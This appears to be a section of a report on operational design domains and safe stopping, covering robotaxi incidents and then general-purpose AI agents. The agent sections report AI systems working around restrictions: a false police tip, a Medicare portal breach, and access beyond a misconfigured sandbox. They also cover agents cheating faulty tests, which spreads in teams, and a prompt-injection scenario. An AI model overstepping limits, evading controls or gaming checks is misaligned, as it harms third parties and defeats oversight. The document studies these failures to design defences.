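Even a short move to a better stopping place can cause harm. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, but its software lost track of the pedestrian, and the car then pulled over with the person trapped underneath. It should have stayed where it was until someone had located the pedestrian, even though clearing the lane is usually sensible after a minor collision.

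A stopped car can also endanger people elsewhere by delaying emergency crews, as robotaxis did when they got in the way of San Francisco's fire department. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 incidents happened near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with one of the country's busiest emergency services. A citywide average would not show this concentration. A safety case that counts only collisions would leave out the delays.

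The risk grows when many cars stop for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at one point. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo designs its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, so the dark lights alone did not put the cars outside the conditions they were designed for.

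According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day but sometimes, as a safeguard, sent staff requests to confirm that a crossing was safe. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

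Such a system can fail suddenly. As an invented example, suppose a fleet of cars reaches 200 dark junctions a minute, and ten operators each answer two requests a minute. If the cars ask for help at 5% of the junctions, the operators receive ten requests a minute and can easily cope. If the cars ask at 15%, the operators receive 30 requests a minute but can answer only 20. The queue then initially grows by ten cars a minute, a problem that a test with one car at one dark junction would not reveal.

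In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car separately. Smith also speculates that poor management of the queue could have lengthened the delays.

The power cut may have affected the connection as well. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could strand hundreds of robotaxis. Koopman and Widen describe an earlier mass stranding, which the operator blamed on a crowd at a nearby concert overloading the mobile network. Remote help is therefore least dependable in some of the situations where it is most needed.

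Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. To justify the change, Waymo would need to show that the cars' unconfirmed decisions are safe enough, including at junctions where a police officer is directing traffic.

### What the rules require at the boundary

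Germany's Road Traffic Act, as Brettin and colleagues translate it, requires an autonomous vehicle to recognise its own limits. The vehicle must put itself into a state that minimises risk when it reaches a system limit or the edge of its defined operating range, or when a fault impairs its driving. A separate ordinance requires a remote operator to assess the situation afterwards. Brettin and colleagues find it unclear whether a car at its limit may continue directly with remote help or must stop first.

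Germany's 2025 regulation on remotely driven vehicles requires companies to define where and in which conditions they will operate, including network coverage and weather. The vehicles must be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the regulation does not specify in detail how. The European rules for fully automated vehicles define this manoeuvre as stopping the vehicle in a safe condition to minimise risk.

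Standards and guides add detail, although they are not laws. Under ISO 34503, a system that reaches the edge of its ODD should begin a minimal risk manoeuvre or hand over to a user who is ready to drive. Under J3016, a system that leaves its ODD should also perform a fallback, but it may continue briefly after a sudden change, such as bad weather or hidden lane markings. BSI Flex 1886, a British guide to remote operation, calls for enough self-driving ability on board to carry out the manoeuvre if the connection fails. It warns that stopping in a straight line is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations.

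The definition of a minimal risk condition remains weak. Smith has argued for years that J3016 should set a minimum standard for the stop. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, and waits for remote help, arguably doesn't belong in the class of systems that need no human fallback. Such a standard would give manufacturers a reason to make their cars stop somewhere better.

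Duties that apply to one vehicle at its limit also barely address a whole fleet stopping at once. American authorities began to tackle the effects on emergency services in 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans. In July, NHTSA identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from the cars' makers, according to Moon's *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026). The same month, a San Francisco supervisor called for fines, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

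Fines may encourage companies to prepare, but they come only after an emergency crew has lost time. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman argues that after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis would respond properly to an earthquake. Because a written plan would not be enough, makers could rehearse losing traffic lights, mobile networks and most remote staff at once, first in simulation and then with part of the fleet on closed roads, and measure how long an ambulance would take to get through.

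## General-purpose AI models and agents

Unlike the suburban car, which only drives on mapped streets, a general-purpose AI model has no fixed task or place. It can write code, summarise a contract or answer a medical question. If developers connect such a model to email, a web browser or a payment system and let it carry out tasks by itself, it becomes an agent. Its surroundings then include everything it can reach through those connections.

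Some methods used for cars don't work for general-purpose agents because they depend on facts about roads, such as a pedestrian's top speed or the number of cut-ins per hour. No comparable limit applies to what a stranger can write in an email, and analysts can't count the kinds of request that users will invent next month. Analysts can still list the interacting entities, go through the agent's decisions and write hazardous scenarios, but only after somebody has stated what the agent is for.

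### An ODD for a general system

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, proposes writing an operational design domain for general AI systems. Most audits examine a model's general properties without stating where anyone will use it. Khlaaf argues that this makes the risk of a general model impossible to assess, because it has too many possible applications. Her ODD has five categories:

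| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Health, law, finance |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people whose data the system uses | End users, people who label training data, human reviewers |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise | Training data, source code, user interface |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that could suffer more than others | Age, disability, race |
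| Assets | Things the organisation needs to protect | Data, money, computing power |

An entry for a human reviewer should also state the reviewer's role, because "a human in the loop" could be there to correct errors, slow the process down or be accountable for the result.

The developer assesses the risks of each intended use separately. Assessors consider the categories in combination, and record each hazard with its trigger and possible effects. One of Khlaaf's examples is software for detecting skin cancer in images. The hazard is that the training data under-represent some groups, the trigger is using the software on someone who is not white, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. She rates this hazard as critical in severity and probable in frequency. The developer then adds safety measures and rates the hazard again.

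Even at the coarsest level, Khlaaf's list gives more than 5,000 combinations for each application, so assessors would have to choose which ones to examine closely, as they do with decision tables for cars. She also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

The list has two further gaps when applied to an agent. An entry such as "health" doesn't specify anything a monitor can measure, and no category covers the actions the system may take. The second gap is understandable because Khlaaf was writing in 2023 about models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, which mainly produced text and images. She encourages organisations to add categories, and for an agent, they should add permitted actions first.

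### An agent for email and bookings

Suppose a firm of 40 people gives an agent its shared inbox and its travel bookings. The model's developer has never seen this inbox, so the firm has to describe its own conditions, much as the operator of a robotaxi service has to describe its streets. Its ODD might include:

| | Inside the ODD | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Shared inbox, calendar, one travel site | Other websites, the accounts system |
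| Data | Customers' contact details, staff travel preferences | Payroll, medical notes, passwords |
| Counterparties | Staff, existing customers, listed hotels and airlines | Everyone else |
| Actions | Answering routine questions, booking trips of up to €800 | Agreeing contracts, paying new accounts, deleting records |

The firm can enforce many of these limits outside the model. If the agent has no login for the accounts system, it cannot change a supplier's bank details there, even if someone emails it a request to do so. The firm can set the agent's payment card to decline any booking above €800. The card also needs a monthly limit, because otherwise the agent could make 50 bookings of €700 without breaking the rule.

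Limits that depend on the meaning of words are harder to enforce. The ODD excludes contracts, but a friendly email promising delivery by Friday might bind the firm as much as a signed order would. Software can easily check a recipient or a price, but it has to interpret the text to catch the promise, and it may misread it.

Messages in the inbox can involve all four kinds of behaviour. Ordinary behaviour includes a customer forwarding a long conversation that contains someone else's address. A hotel might confirm the wrong date by mistake. An employee misuses the agent by describing a private holiday as a site visit so that the agent will book it. The EU AI Act's definition of misuse also covers interaction with other systems, such as a hotel's own booking agent. A hostile sender might pose as a customer or hide instructions to the agent in an attachment.

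An email agent receives both its instructions and its information as text, so instructions hidden in a stranger's message could work as commands. This risk has no close equivalent on the road, where a pedestrian can make the suburban car stop but can't normally give it a new destination. The firm should accept instructions only from staff accounts, and should not rely on the model alone to separate instructions from information.

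The formula for hazardous scenarios still works. For example, the agent is answering a customer's question about a visit, an attacker controls the customer's account, and the agent sends the attacker the director's travel schedule. The firm could also adapt the reference driver by asking what a competent and careful human assistant would do. Such an assistant might phone the customer before sending the whole schedule, so the agent should refer the request to a person.

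An excursion begins if the agent keeps working after any of the stated conditions no longer holds. Suppose an administrator accidentally gives it access to the payroll folder, and it uses a salary file to answer a question. A monitor that checks which files the agent opens could detect this. It could not detect the hijacked account, because the address is on the list and answering a question is a permitted action. The firm therefore has to keep permitted actions reasonably harmless in case the sender is an impostor.

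A minimal risk condition for this agent might be that it sends and buys nothing more, saves its drafts and a record of its actions, and alerts a named person. Emails it has already scheduled would still go out unless the stop procedure also cancelled them.

Stopping can also cause harm. Suppose the agent has paid for a non-refundable flight out and has a 30-minute hold on a return seat. If it stops and nobody reads the alert for two hours, the traveller may have no way home. The firm could let the agent finish booking both flights before it stops, or require it to hold both seats before paying for either. The firm has to choose in advance, because the agent may stop at any point in a task.

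### Boundaries that existed only on paper

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had acted in unintended ways on real websites during tests and internal use (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). It said Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and in other cases had worked around restrictions. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

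Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The model had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which belonged to the site. The submission was marked as spam and never reached the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates Anthropic's notification to 7 October, 81 days later.

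The task let the model work on random pages of the live web, where submitting a form can reach a real person. No effective barrier separated reading a page from sending something to its owner, so safety depended on the model stopping on its own. Anthropic attributes most of the reported behaviour to what it calls persistence, where Claude, unable to complete a task as given, works around a restriction instead of stopping.

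A persistent agent may try one route after another until it gets past a limit and leaves its design domain, whereas the suburban car meets floodwater by chance. If agents met a restriction 100,000 times a day and got past it once in every 10,000 attempts, there would be ten excursions a day. The monitor and the limits should therefore be outside the agent, where it can't alter them.

An OpenAI agent caused a more serious incident on 19 June. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent was running inside the company without the safeguards typical of public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian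 Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or personal information.

The task specified a subject, but that did not limit the agent to information it was entitled to use. In practice, the last barrier was the portal's own security, which OpenAI did not control. The agent's failed attempt to get data from the first health body was a warning. If a monitor had ended the task as soon as a site denied the agent access to non-public data, the agent would not have gone on to the second health body.

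OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs, but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability, so other people might have been able to exploit it throughout that time. Reviewing old records can help improve the next version of an agent, but it cannot stop an agent that is already operating outside its design domain.

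Testers may be wrong about whether a test environment is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier tests in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have been online. It missed the fourth because the search left out other transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. A simple precaution would be to try to reach an outside address before each test and cancel the test if the attempt succeeds.

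Anthropic has since added monitoring software similar to a vehicle's ODD monitor. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the software looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have caught the false police tip, because that task required web access and filling in a form looks ordinary.

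Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) says the restriction will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. Cutting access is a more dependable boundary because it doesn't require software to recognise a bad action, but tests without the live web also reveal less about how an agent will behave on it.

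### Agents that work in teams

An email agent will increasingly deal with other agents, including some that work for the same firm. Testing each of these agents alone may not predict how they will behave in a team.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

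Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16. Each team shared a file showing the code its members had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated, although the file was still empty, so they had nobody to copy. In a further experiment, Vaid traced the increase to one sentence telling team members that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When single agents received that sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 cheated. A developer could easily add such a sentence without thinking that it affected safety.

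Cheating could also spread by imitation. From the second round on, the shared file labelled code as accepted if it had passed the tests, so teammates could take a successful cheat as an example to follow. Testing one agent alone cannot show whether it would copy such an example.

These results weaken the case for the common safeguard of having one agent check another. Suppose each agent breaks a rule in 7% of tasks when tested alone. If their failures are independent, both break it in about 0.5% of tasks. If a sentence in their instructions raises each agent's rate to 44%, the rate among those 68 agents, both break it in about 19% of tasks, and more often if one copies the other.

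The experiments used programming problems, and agents may behave differently when cheating would clearly hurt someone. But the increase was large enough to justify testing agents in groups, with the exact instructions they will have in service, and including one that misbehaves to see whether the others copy it.

### Whether a narrow domain defeats the purpose

People want a general agent because it can handle requests that nobody listed. A firm that has to define every tool, counterparty and action in advance may lose much of that benefit, and ordinary booking software might have been enough.

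Khlaaf answers with a comparison to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not a generic vehicle. She considers it unproductive to assume that developers must first evaluate a general model for every conceivable task. The comparison supports assessing one use at a time, but a model's use can change far more easily than an aircraft's design. A user can move a model from travel bookings to medical advice in a single message, so an assessment for one use protects people only if something keeps the model to that use.

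Another answer is that the limits exist even if nobody has written them down. In *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, Weyns and Andersson (2023) argue that this is true of all software. They define a system's ODD as the combinations of usefulness and surroundings in which it meets its requirements. In their example, a wireless sensor network can send 30 packets of data a second when interference is low, but only 10 at the worst level it was designed for. The network would have these limits even without a written ODD, and an agent's capabilities would be limited in the same way. However, they acknowledge that defining the ODD of a real system completely is often difficult or impossible, and that learning software makes it harder.

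They also propose that a system facing unforeseen conditions could go to a safe state and then extend its own ODD, although they describe parts of this design as speculative. Letting a persistent agent extend its own ODD would be dangerous, because the agent could remove the limits meant to stop it. Someone outside the system should approve each extension on the basis of new evidence.

The most practical response is to restrict the agent's actions more tightly than the subjects it can handle. The firm's agent could read emails and draft answers on any subject, but send emails and buy things only within the ODD. Suppose it receives 500 emails a day and refers 4% of them to a person, who spends two minutes on each. These 20 referrals take 40 minutes a day, and the agent handles the other 480 emails itself. If staff approve nearly every referral of a certain kind, the firm could consider adding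 that kind to the ODD, after checking that staff read the referrals they approve.

The same approach suits an agent that researches subjects across the open web, where nobody could list every site. Its rules could allow it to read any public page, forbid it to submit forms, and require it to stop when a site refuses access. Software outside the agents could have prevented both the false police tip and the Medicare breach by enforcing those rules, without restricting the subjects the agents could research.

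The objection is strongest for agents that have to act on sites nobody has listed, for example by filling in forms to compare insurance quotes. Rules loose enough for that work could also let an agent send the police a false tip. The developer would have to rely on the model's judgement about which forms to submit, and Anthropic's account of persistence is a reason not to rely on it yet.
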